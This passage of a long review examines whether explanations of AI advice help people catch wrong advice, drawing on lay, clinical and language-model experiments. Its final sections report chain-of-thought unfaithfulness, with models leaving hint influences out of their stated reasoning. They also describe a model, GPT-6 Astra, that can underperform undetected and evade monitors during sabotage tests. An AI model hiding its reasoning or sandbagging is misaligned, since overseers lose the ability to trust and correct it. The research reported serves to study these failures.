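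The experiment also tested a more detailed display. The language model had judged each price once from the photographs, once from the car's specifications and once from both together. Some participants saw all three judgements instead of only the one based on both. When the first two agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered the correct override rate from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the first two disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

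People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the advertisements so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two judgements agreed. Outside the experiment, agreement might well indicate accuracy, and giving it some weight would then be sensible. However, one model produced both judgements and could have made the same mistake twice.

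Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a similar pattern with 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public. Participants were given advice that was right 80% of the time and judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Adding written reasons to the advice made people accept more of it, both right and wrong. When the advice was wrong, the share of wrong decisions rose from 66% to 75% among the tutors and from about 76% to 80% among the public. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. Highlighting the relevant words had no significant effect on over-reliance.

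The explanations also took time to read. People needed about 7 seconds to judge a case without any software and 10 to 12 seconds when the software gave written reasons. They could have checked the advice faster by ignoring the explanation and judging the case themselves.

### When explanations help people check an answer

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the effort. If so, an explanation should help when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task.

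Suppose a worker would give up two minutes to avoid a mistake, and one in five recommendations is wrong. Checking a recommendation is then worth at most 0.2 × 120 = 24 seconds to her. If the only way to check is to do the task herself, which takes a minute, she will accept the advice unchecked. She would check an explanation if it took 10 seconds, but not if it took 50. These numbers are invented, and few people calculate like this, but the example shows why a long and thorough explanation may not protect anyone.

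Vasconcelos and her colleagues tested when explanations reduce over-reliance on software. In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from simulated software. Explanations reduced over-reliance in large, difficult mazes, where finding the exit took a long time but checking whether a marked path crossed a wall was quick. They made little difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit about as quickly as they could check the path. Explanations that were harder to read had less effect. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

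*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, states the condition more strictly, arguing that an explanation helps only so far as it lets the reader verify that the answer is correct. Describing the software's reasoning isn't enough. The path through a maze meets this condition because it proves the answer, but a list of factors behind a flat's price does not, because a buyer can agree that the flat has three bathrooms and still not know what it is worth.

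The two accounts mostly agree, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is effort, a designer can shorten the explanation or an employer can reward people for catching errors. If people cannot verify the answer, neither remedy will help much. A loan officer can check whether an applicant missed a payment, but no explanation can prove that the applicant will default next year. Fok and Weld think most decisions people want software to help with are of this second kind.

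This fits the results on house prices and used cars, where the explanations contained no independent evidence of the right price. The law school questions are harder to explain this way. Their answers follow from the text, so a good explanation could in principle prove an answer correct, yet explanations did not help there either. Perhaps checking a written argument takes about as much work as solving the problem. If so, the effort of checking explains the result better than verifiability does.

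### Making people decide first

If people accept advice because checking it takes effort, software could make them think before accepting it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to replace in meals. One group decided before seeing the advice and could then change their decision. Another had to wait for the advice, and a third saw it only on request.

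Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so choosing a display by its ratings would again have meant choosing a less safe one. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a design that works on average may do little for those who most need it.

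The third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since people who had already estimated the prices corrected the overpriced flat's price equally well with and without the formula. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first or later. They ran a separate experiment that also differed in other ways, such as the amount of practice.

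A drawback of deciding first is that people have to do the whole task themselves. An organisation could require it only for decisions where a mistake would be serious, but it would need to know in advance which those were.

### Warning people about errors

A warning is easier to provide than an explanation. Vicente and Matute asked people to pretend to be doctors and, with advice from simulated software, classify tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to which of two colours of cell was more common. The software classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly but was always wrong about one type, in which the colours were split 60 to 40. Participants saw no explanation and didn't need one, because they could check the advice by looking at the picture.

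The table shows how often people made mistakes on the samples for which the software gave wrong advice.

| | Warning about errors | No warning | No software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 students) | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| Experiment 2 (198 people online) | 17% | 30% | not tested |
| Experiment 3 (243 people online) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, one group read a warning that 20% of the recommendations were wrong. The warning's benefit was statistically significant only in the second half of the samples, by which time people without a warning had begun to accept more of the bad advice. Another group read that 80% were correct, and made mistakes on 20% of these samples. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy. That may be true, but the difference between those two groups was far from statistically significant.

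In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also helped. The third experiment repeated this test with a similar group and found no significant benefit while the software was on. People who worked without the software were almost always right about the same samples, so its advice made participants much worse at an easy task.

The warning may still have had some effect after the researchers switched the software off. People who had received no warning then made mistakes on 24% of the samples of this type, significantly more than the 6% among people who had never used the software. People who had received the warning made mistakes on 15%, which was not significantly different from 6%.

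These results suggest that giving people an easy way to check the software may not be enough. Checking took very little effort, yet many people still accepted the wrong answer. They may have doubted what they saw, or had too little reason to care because nobody's health was at stake.

People also followed many wrong recommendations despite having a fairly accurate sense of how often the software made mistakes. In the first experiment, participants who received no warning estimated afterwards that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. Knowing the error rate can make someone more careful in general, but they still can't tell from it which recommendation to reject.

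A warning about a particular case can do that, as the message about the unusual flat did. The researchers could write that message because they already knew which flats the model would overprice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. They did not test this, and such a model would miss some unusual cases and flag some ordinary ones.

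## Experiments with clinicians

Students playing doctors have no medical training to help them question an explanation. A real clinician who sees that software diagnosed pneumonia from a patient's bones ought to realise that something is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians notice such errors in a randomised trial, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) in 2023.

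### Heat maps from a biased model

The researchers recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each worked through nine vignettes, short case descriptions that included a patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, a news magazine for hospital doctors, they saw two vignettes without software, then six with a model's predictions, and finally one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

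Three of the six predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety. One of these models rated pneumonia as highly likely for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map with every prediction. The biased models' maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients.

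Without software, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with each kind of prediction.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions had lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points. Heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, and this difference was not statistically significant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an example from a patient who did not have pneumonia. The model had clearly highlighted features outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

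Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of people without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. The biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases their patients did not have. In a hospital, such mistakes could result in unnecessary antibiotics and a delay in finding the real cause of a patient's symptoms.

Every clinician did the vignettes without software first, so tiredness could have lowered the later scores. But accuracy rose on the standard model's vignettes, which also came later. The order doesn't affect the comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps, because the researchers assigned people to those two groups at random.

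The fault was so visible that the trial is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch faults of this kind. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected the participants to notice it. A model with a subtler bias, such as one that responds to portable X-ray machines, would produce a less suspicious heat map.

### Why the clinicians missed the fault

Some clinicians may have paid little attention to the heat maps. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* tracked the gaze of 19 intensive care physicians as they prescribed treatment in a hospital's simulation suite. The physicians looked at the advice significantly more when it was unsafe, but they did not look appreciably more at any of the four kinds of explanation beside it. They seem to have noticed that the advice was odd without turning to the explanation to find out why.

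Others may have looked at the heat map without knowing how to interpret it. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The participants treat hospital patients but aren't specialists in reading X-rays, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the maps better.

A clinician can also notice that a heat map is strange but give the software the benefit of the doubt. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, showed heat maps of ultrasound scans to ten clinicians, none of whom had used such maps to analyse images. One complained that the highlighted areas often made no sense, and that nobody could analyse that part of the scan with the naked eye, "but maybe the algorithm can". Anyone who reasons like this will not treat an absurd explanation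 as evidence of a fault. The reasoning is understandable, since hospitals buy such software partly because it can find things that people miss.

A clinician who recognised the fault would still have had to diagnose the patient. Without software, the participants were wrong in 27% of their judgements, so rejecting a biased prediction would not always have led them to the right answer.

### What vignettes leave out

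In a hospital, a doctor who doubted a prediction could examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, so she might catch more errors than in an online survey. But she would also be busier, and she might become less watchful if the software had been right for weeks before its first serious mistake. The trial cannot show which of these effects is stronger, or whether clinicians would learn to distrust a biased model after using it for months.

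*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians using such software, only two of which took place in real clinical settings. It also cites two deployments, one to prevent blood clots in hospitalised children and one to help emergency departments decide who needs care first. In both, clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change.

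Clinicians who over-rely on software in a vignette may ignore it on a ward. Ignoring it would protect patients from a biased model but also deprive them of the benefits of a good one. Explanations might then help persuade clinicians to accept correct advice, which is a different purpose from catching errors.

### Separating the explanation from the prediction

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether patients' lung cancer would be controlled. With a model's predictions and SHAP values, they correctly identified 87% of the patients whose cancer was controlled, up from 72% without either. The predictions alone might have produced the whole improvement.

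Three other experiments added a middle stage in which clinicians saw only the prediction.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The software looked for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two signs of it. Its explanations named these features and outlined them on the photograph, which made them much more specific than an ordinary heat map.

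In a study by Nicolson and colleagues, ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The model's explanation showed parts of earlier scans that it had scored as similar, with heat maps marking the matching areas.

In He, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases of type 2 diabetes. The explanation listed the factors, and pairs of factors, that had raised or lowered the recommended dose. The researchers measured each clinician's error against the dose chosen by three specialists.

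| | No software | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma: balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Age of fetus: average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Insulin: average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that clinicians identified correctly. In all three experiments, the improvement after explanations were added was too small to be statistically significant. Explanations could still have a small benefit, especially since two of the experiments had ten or fewer clinicians. But every clinician saw the explanations last, so the improvement could also have come from practice.

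Confidence increased in all three experiments when clinicians saw explanations. In the melanoma experiment, it rose by about 12% and trust in the software by about 18%, although accuracy hardly changed. Clinicians also agreed with the software slightly more often. When its diagnosis was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. This increase was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that explanations helped clinicians catch mistakes.

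In the last stage of the melanoma experiment, clinicians were also told how certain the software was. They should have trusted uncertain diagnoses less, but their average trust was almost identical for certain and uncertain ones (6.95 and 6.96 out of 10).

The title of the melanoma paper presents greater trust and confidence as an achievement. That is reasonable if the aim is to persuade dermatologists to use accurate software. The software had a balanced accuracy of 81% on its test photographs, so the clinicians would probably have done better by following it more often. But they could have learned that only from a validation study, not from the explanations.

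### Clinicians who did worse with explanations

Clinicians' individual results for fetal age varied widely around the average. With explanations, six of the ten became more accurate and four became less accurate. The changes ranged from an improvement of 7.1 days to a worsening of 4.6 days.

One clinician whose error fell by 7.1 days agreed with the model on 49% of scans before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so she could have improved just by copying it more. Another clinician's error fell by the same amount, but her agreement rose only from 29% to 37%, so copying doesn't account for every gain.

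A third clinician had agreed with the model on 97% of scans. She wrote that the explanations had made her lose interest in the algorithm's predictions, and she stopped revealing them. Her agreement fell to 69% and her error rose by 4.4 days. The unconvincing explanations led her to ignore advice that was much better than her own estimates, though the same reaction would have protected patients if the model had been badly wrong.

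Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict which clinicians would benefit from explanations. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had been helpful tended to be those who had improved, but a hospital can't use this to decide in advance who should see explanations. With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a moderately useful predictor. Nobody repeated the test to see whether the same people did badly again, so some of the differences between participants may also be ordinary variation.

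The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, and they had no training in judging age by eye. They may therefore have deferred to the model more than they would in their usual work. After the experiment, their average rating of how comfortable they would be using such software in their practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

### False explanations and corrected ones

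The JAMA trial paired wrong predictions with explanations that showed the reason for the error. The insulin researchers also tried nearly the opposite. In ten cases, they kept the recommended dose but made its explanation false by shuffling the factors and their contributions, so that a factor might get a number that belonged to another. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations would make sense, even for a rare patient. The clinicians did not know that anything was wrong.

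Unlike the biased heat maps, the false explanations had a clear effect. They reduced the benefit of the software and in some cases reversed it, and they affected junior doctors most. But the score used to measure benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A doctor who kept the right dose but felt less sure of it could have lost points, even though doubt was a reasonable response to a nonsensical explanation. The result shows that false explanations can do harm, but it doesn't show how many patients would have received a worse dose.

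The method that produced the normal explanations raises a more serious problem. He and colleagues began with a variant of SHAP and found that some of its explanations conflicted with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3 the day before, and his blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. These changes are a reason to give more insulin, but the explanation presented them as a reason to give less. The researchers added rules to prevent such explanations, and the final version presented the changes as a reason to give more.

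These rules changed the explanation but not the model. If the original explanation was miscalculated, the new one may be more faithful. But if the model really had lowered the dose because the patient's glucose rose, the new explanation hid a dangerous fault from the doctor. Deleting asthma from the pneumonia model's explanations while keeping its asthma rule would have the same effect.

The specialists liked the changed explanations. The share of the factors they considered most important that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. This share measures how plausible the explanations were. To protect patients, the researchers could have treated each conflict between an explanation and medical knowledge as a possible error in the model and investigated it before changing the explanation.

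### What separates the successes from the failures

Jackson and colleagues limited their review to studies with at least 30 clinicians, which excluded many of the small experiments on medical images. Thirteen of the studies they reviewed compared performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six (including the JAMA trial), and made it worse in two.

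The five successes are weak evidence that explanations protect patients from wrong advice:

- Gomez and colleagues' *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct.
- Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found a benefit from correct advice, as the title indicates.
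- Senoner and colleagues, and Prinster and colleagues in a separate study of chest X-rays, found that explanations improved performance overall but made people accept wrong advice more often.
- For the fifth, Yoon and colleagues' study of retinal disease, the review does not report separate results for wrong advice.

The mixed results are unsurprising if explanations mostly make clinicians accept more advice, as they did many lay readers. Explanations did harm in two of the studies, one by Tschandl and colleagues on skin cancer and one by Carmichael and colleagues on ambiguous software outputs shown to specialist optometrists. Jackson and colleagues suggest that explanations can harm performance when they make people accept wrong advice often enough. This does not account for every result. In two other studies, on suicide prevention and on diagnosing COVID-19, clinicians trusted the software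 less when its wrong advice came with an explanation.

The type of explanation might also matter. Prinster and colleagues found that explanations of an individual prediction improved performance more than general information about the model. But two studies that compared different explanations of individual predictions found no difference in performance. In medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations using similar examples or named medical concepts had better results than heat maps, including in some tests of over-reliance. However, the named concepts in the melanoma software and the similar examples in the fetal age software did not significantly improve accuracy. A hospital therefore has some reason to try these types first, but not to assume that they work.

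Experience has no consistent effect on how much AI advice helps. Of 17 studies in the review that compared experts with non-experts, nine found similar benefits, six found that non-experts benefited more, and two found that experts did. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. This makes sense because experts can more often recognize wrong advice, though beginners have more to gain from good advice.

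The results on who benefits from explanations are harder to reconcile. Junior doctors' insulin doses improved significantly with the software and its explanations, while senior doctors' changed little. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy, the technique used to take the photographs, gained most from explanations. Those who rarely practised dermoscopy were less accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone.

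The content of the explanations may be responsible. A junior doctor can check a blood glucose reading, though she may not know how much it should change the dose, but someone who has rarely examined moles under magnification can't check whether the software has correctly identified an unusual pattern of lines. If content is responsible, the same display may help one group and mislead another. None of these experiments tested this directly, and the correlation with experience in the melanoma study was weak (0.2).

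Researchers have barely studied how time pressure affects the use of explanations. The review describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which doctors working without software were worse at diagnosing lung cancer when they had a time limit. With software, they did as well as doctors who had no time limit. This shows that advice can help when time is short, but also that hurried doctors rely on it. Their reliance would be dangerous if the advice were wrong, and it is unclear whether they would read an explanation.

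### Flags instead of recommendations

If clinicians follow biased advice even when it comes with an explanation, software could give them less advice. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), with 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public. Participants read summaries of eight calls to an imaginary crisis line, each about a man having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

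The researchers randomly varied whether each man was Black or white and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. Without software, neither race nor religion significantly affected participants' decisions. Other participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had biased to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some of them received recommendations to call the police, while others received only flags for "risk of violence", which left the decision to them.

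The table shows the clinicians' odds ratios and 95% confidence intervals with the biased model. A ratio of 1 means no effect. If a clinician would call the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 means the clinician would call the police for about 40% of Black men in the same situation.

| Effect on the odds of calling the police | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| The man is Black, not white | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
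| The summary says that he is Muslim | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| The model points to the police | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

Recommendations made the clinicians' decisions discriminatory, while flags had no significant effect. The last row is the clearest evidence that the wording mattered, because the two intervals don't overlap. The evidence on race is weaker, because a calculation from the published figures indicates that the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be due to chance. For Muslim men, the difference between the two wordings is statistically significant.

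Flags also reduced the influence of good advice. When the model was unbiased, a recommendation to call the police multiplied the clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. A hospital that switches to flags may therefore lose some of the benefit of an accurate model. Adam and colleagues measured whether decisions differed by race and religion, not whether sending the police was right for each call, so their results cannot show whether reducing the influence of biased advice is worth that loss.

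The summaries also stated each man's race outright, which may have put participants on guard against prejudice in a way that hearing only a name or an accent would not.

### Making clinicians doubt the advice

A flag leaves the decision to the clinician but doesn't give her a reason to question the software. An explanation designed to make her weigh alternatives does give her one. Ud Din and colleagues count two small imaging studies as improving safety, and both used explanations of this kind. These studies are the most direct evidence that an explanation can protect patients from wrong output.

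Nicolson and colleagues suggest using designs that force clinicians to think, so that they examine the explanations. Such designs have reduced over-reliance among lay people. But one of them, asking people to decide before they see the advice, may not suit clinicians. Jackson and colleagues describe a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which clinicians performed better when they saw the software's recommendation first. One study isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to test these designs on clinicians before hospitals adopt them.

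Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tried to provoke doubt through the form of the advice itself. They gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases, each with 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure to choose from. Five specialists had rated every option in advance, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

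Each physician received one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. The researchers expected that physicians who were planning one of the options to avoid would stop and think about the patient again.

| | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 47.1% | – |
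| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given a list of options to avoid, but none of the three groups using software differed significantly from physicians working without it. When the list of options to avoid was poor, physicians chose the treatments on it in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without software. The list therefore steered some physicians away from good treatments, which can be as harmful as recommending bad ones.

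Sivaraman and colleagues argue that a single recommendation helped physicians overcome poor advice, because they often adjusted it to a similar but better treatment. However, physicians could have beaten the 31.8% in the table by ignoring the software, since 47.1% of their decisions were optimal without it. They also became more likely to choose exactly the treatment it recommended, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. So the experiment is better evidence that physicians can improve on imperfect advice than that they can recognise it.

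The results seem to conflict with those from the crisis line, where the less direct form of advice was safer, but the tasks were very different. On the crisis line, a flag for violence gave participants one simple fact, and they had only two options. A sepsis physician with a list of treatments to avoid still had to choose among a dozen others, and 23 participants in that group wrote that they would rather know what to do than what not to do. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that simpler advice left physicians more attention for the patient. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reassess the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One said it felt as though someone was watching over her decision.

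## Explanations written by language models

The heat maps and factor scores in the clinical experiments came from methods that analysed a model after it had been trained. When a language model explains its own answer, the same system produces both the answer and the reasons.

### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes an explanation of its answer in the same way, and nothing in this procedure requires the explanation to match the calculation that produced the answer.

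Researchers call reasoning that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. If x is the question, r the reasoning and a the answer, the model draws

r from P(r | x), then a from P(a | x, r).

If someone asks for a justification afterwards, the order is reversed:

a from P(a | x), then r from P(r | x, a).

A justification written after the answer can't have influenced it, but a chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, often making it more accurate. The answer also depends directly on the question, though, so something in the question can sway the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

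Suppose a doctor asks a language model about a patient with chest pain, and the patient's record includes a colleague's note saying "probably anxiety". The model mentions the patient's age and normal heart tracing, and concludes that the cause is anxiety. Without the note, it would have recommended a blood test for heart damage. Both stated reasons are true of the patient, but the doctor can't tell from them that the note changed the answer.

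She may not even see the full reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the reasoning. A summary may omit the note even if the full reasoning includes it.

### The hint test

The standard test of faithfulness reproduces this situation on purpose. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is

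switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers.

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this kind of test and found that hints systematically changed models' answers while the chains of thought gave other reasons. Developers then began training "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, which might have been more faithful. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness.

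Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The rates at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the type of training predicted them better than model size. The highest rate came from a newer DeepSeek model, which suggests that low rates are not inevitable. However, the figures depend on the method used to judge whether a model acknowledged a hint. Three automated methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

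A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The answers may also contain fewer acknowledgements because they are shorter, and a keyword search can't distinguish an admission from a passing mention. Either way, someone who reads only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint.

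### Influences from records and other documents

In a hospital or benefits office, a misleading cue is more likely to come from a document than from the person asking the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared cues from these two sources in 15 downloadable models. They gave each model a cue about the user's preferences, such as their politics, and asked a question on which the model took no firm position without the cue. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a document that the model received through a software tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

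The researchers counted how often an answer followed the preference although the chain of thought never stated a decision to do so:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state the decision).

If half the answers follow the cue and 30% of those say so, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the cue. The gap between the tool and the user's message was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another, and telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. The questions were about matters such as politics and ethics, so the rates may not apply to diagnosis. But the colleague's note about anxiety would reach a model through the patient's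 record, and so through a tool rather than the user's message.

Other tests examine whether the reasoning determines the answer. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on Claude models' answers varied substantially between tasks. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, but their step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly. A reader could therefore have found similar reasoning equally convincing for either answer.

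Failing a hint test proves that a model's reasoning left something out, but even when a model passes, the rest of its reasoning may be unfaithful. It could mention the colleague's note and still understate how much the note affected its answer. The hospital could delete the note and compare the model's answers over several runs, as it could with a suspicious marking on an X-ray, but only if somebody already suspected the note.

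### How far developers can monitor GPT-6 Astra

Developers also read chains of thought, mostly with other software, to catch a model breaking rules or sabotaging a task. They call the ease of doing this monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model at the time, states that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and the company's monitors sometimes missed its sabotage.

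OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The company found no evidence that the model was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text, but it still wants ways to check models beyond reading their chain of thought. According to Fortune (2026), some safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about its design, a "looped" network. They fear other companies will copy and extend the design until people can't read the models' reasoning at all.

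This evidence shows that written reasoning can become less revealing from one model to the next, even to a company that sees the whole text, though it does not measure how faithfully Astra explains a diagnosis. A hospital that tested one version's explanations would therefore have to test them again after an update.

### How written reasons affect readers

Most readers cannot run such tests. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw explanations one at a time rated unfaithful and genuine ones equally trustworthy.

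Palod and colleagues tested whether written reasons help people recognise wrong answers. Five groups of 25 people who had finished high school judged a model's answers to eight problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not have solved the problems themselves. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

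| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 45% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 48% |
| Justification written afterwards | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% |

The paper concludes that chains of thought and justifications persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Its figures for chains of thought are better than that conclusion suggests, since acceptance rose by 15 points for right answers and only about 2 for wrong ones. The paper also finds that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference between groups would have to be about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance, and none of the differences in the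 last column is that large. Showing both sides is still a promising idea, as it was when Miller proposed it for other software, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (CHI 2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with responses from a fictional language model. The responses varied in whether the answer was right, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it had links to sources. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, much as written reasons did with the trained tutors. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than supporting details did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

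People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and the contradictions had arisen naturally, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Relying on contradictions to expose wrong answers would also be a poor safeguard, because a model that writes better contradicts itself less often without necessarily giving better answers.

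### Missing reasons are hard to notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one model's moral judgement of a scene, with step-by-step reasoning that the researchers had either left intact or damaged in one of three ways. They asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
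| Intact | 16% |
| Important step left out | 39% |
| Contradiction added | 69% |
| Invented detail added | 66% |

Words such as "definitely" and "obvious" made people less likely to report an error, although they did not raise trust. Trust was mostly linked to whether people agreed with the judgement. Omissions were the most common fault in the reasoning that models produced without interference.

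This suggests that readers may not notice unfaithful reasoning, because the hint test also measures an omission. Park's participants could at least compare the reasoning with the picture and text in front of them, whereas the doctor reading about chest pain would have to notice that the explanation leaves out a note she may not know exists.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people defer to visible reasoning because phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make software seem like a thinking person, and its reputation for superior intelligence makes it seem worth obeying. They want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment of its own, and the evidence above is too mixed to support such a broad recommendation. Palod's participants also accepted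 more right answers after reading a chain of thought, which has some value.

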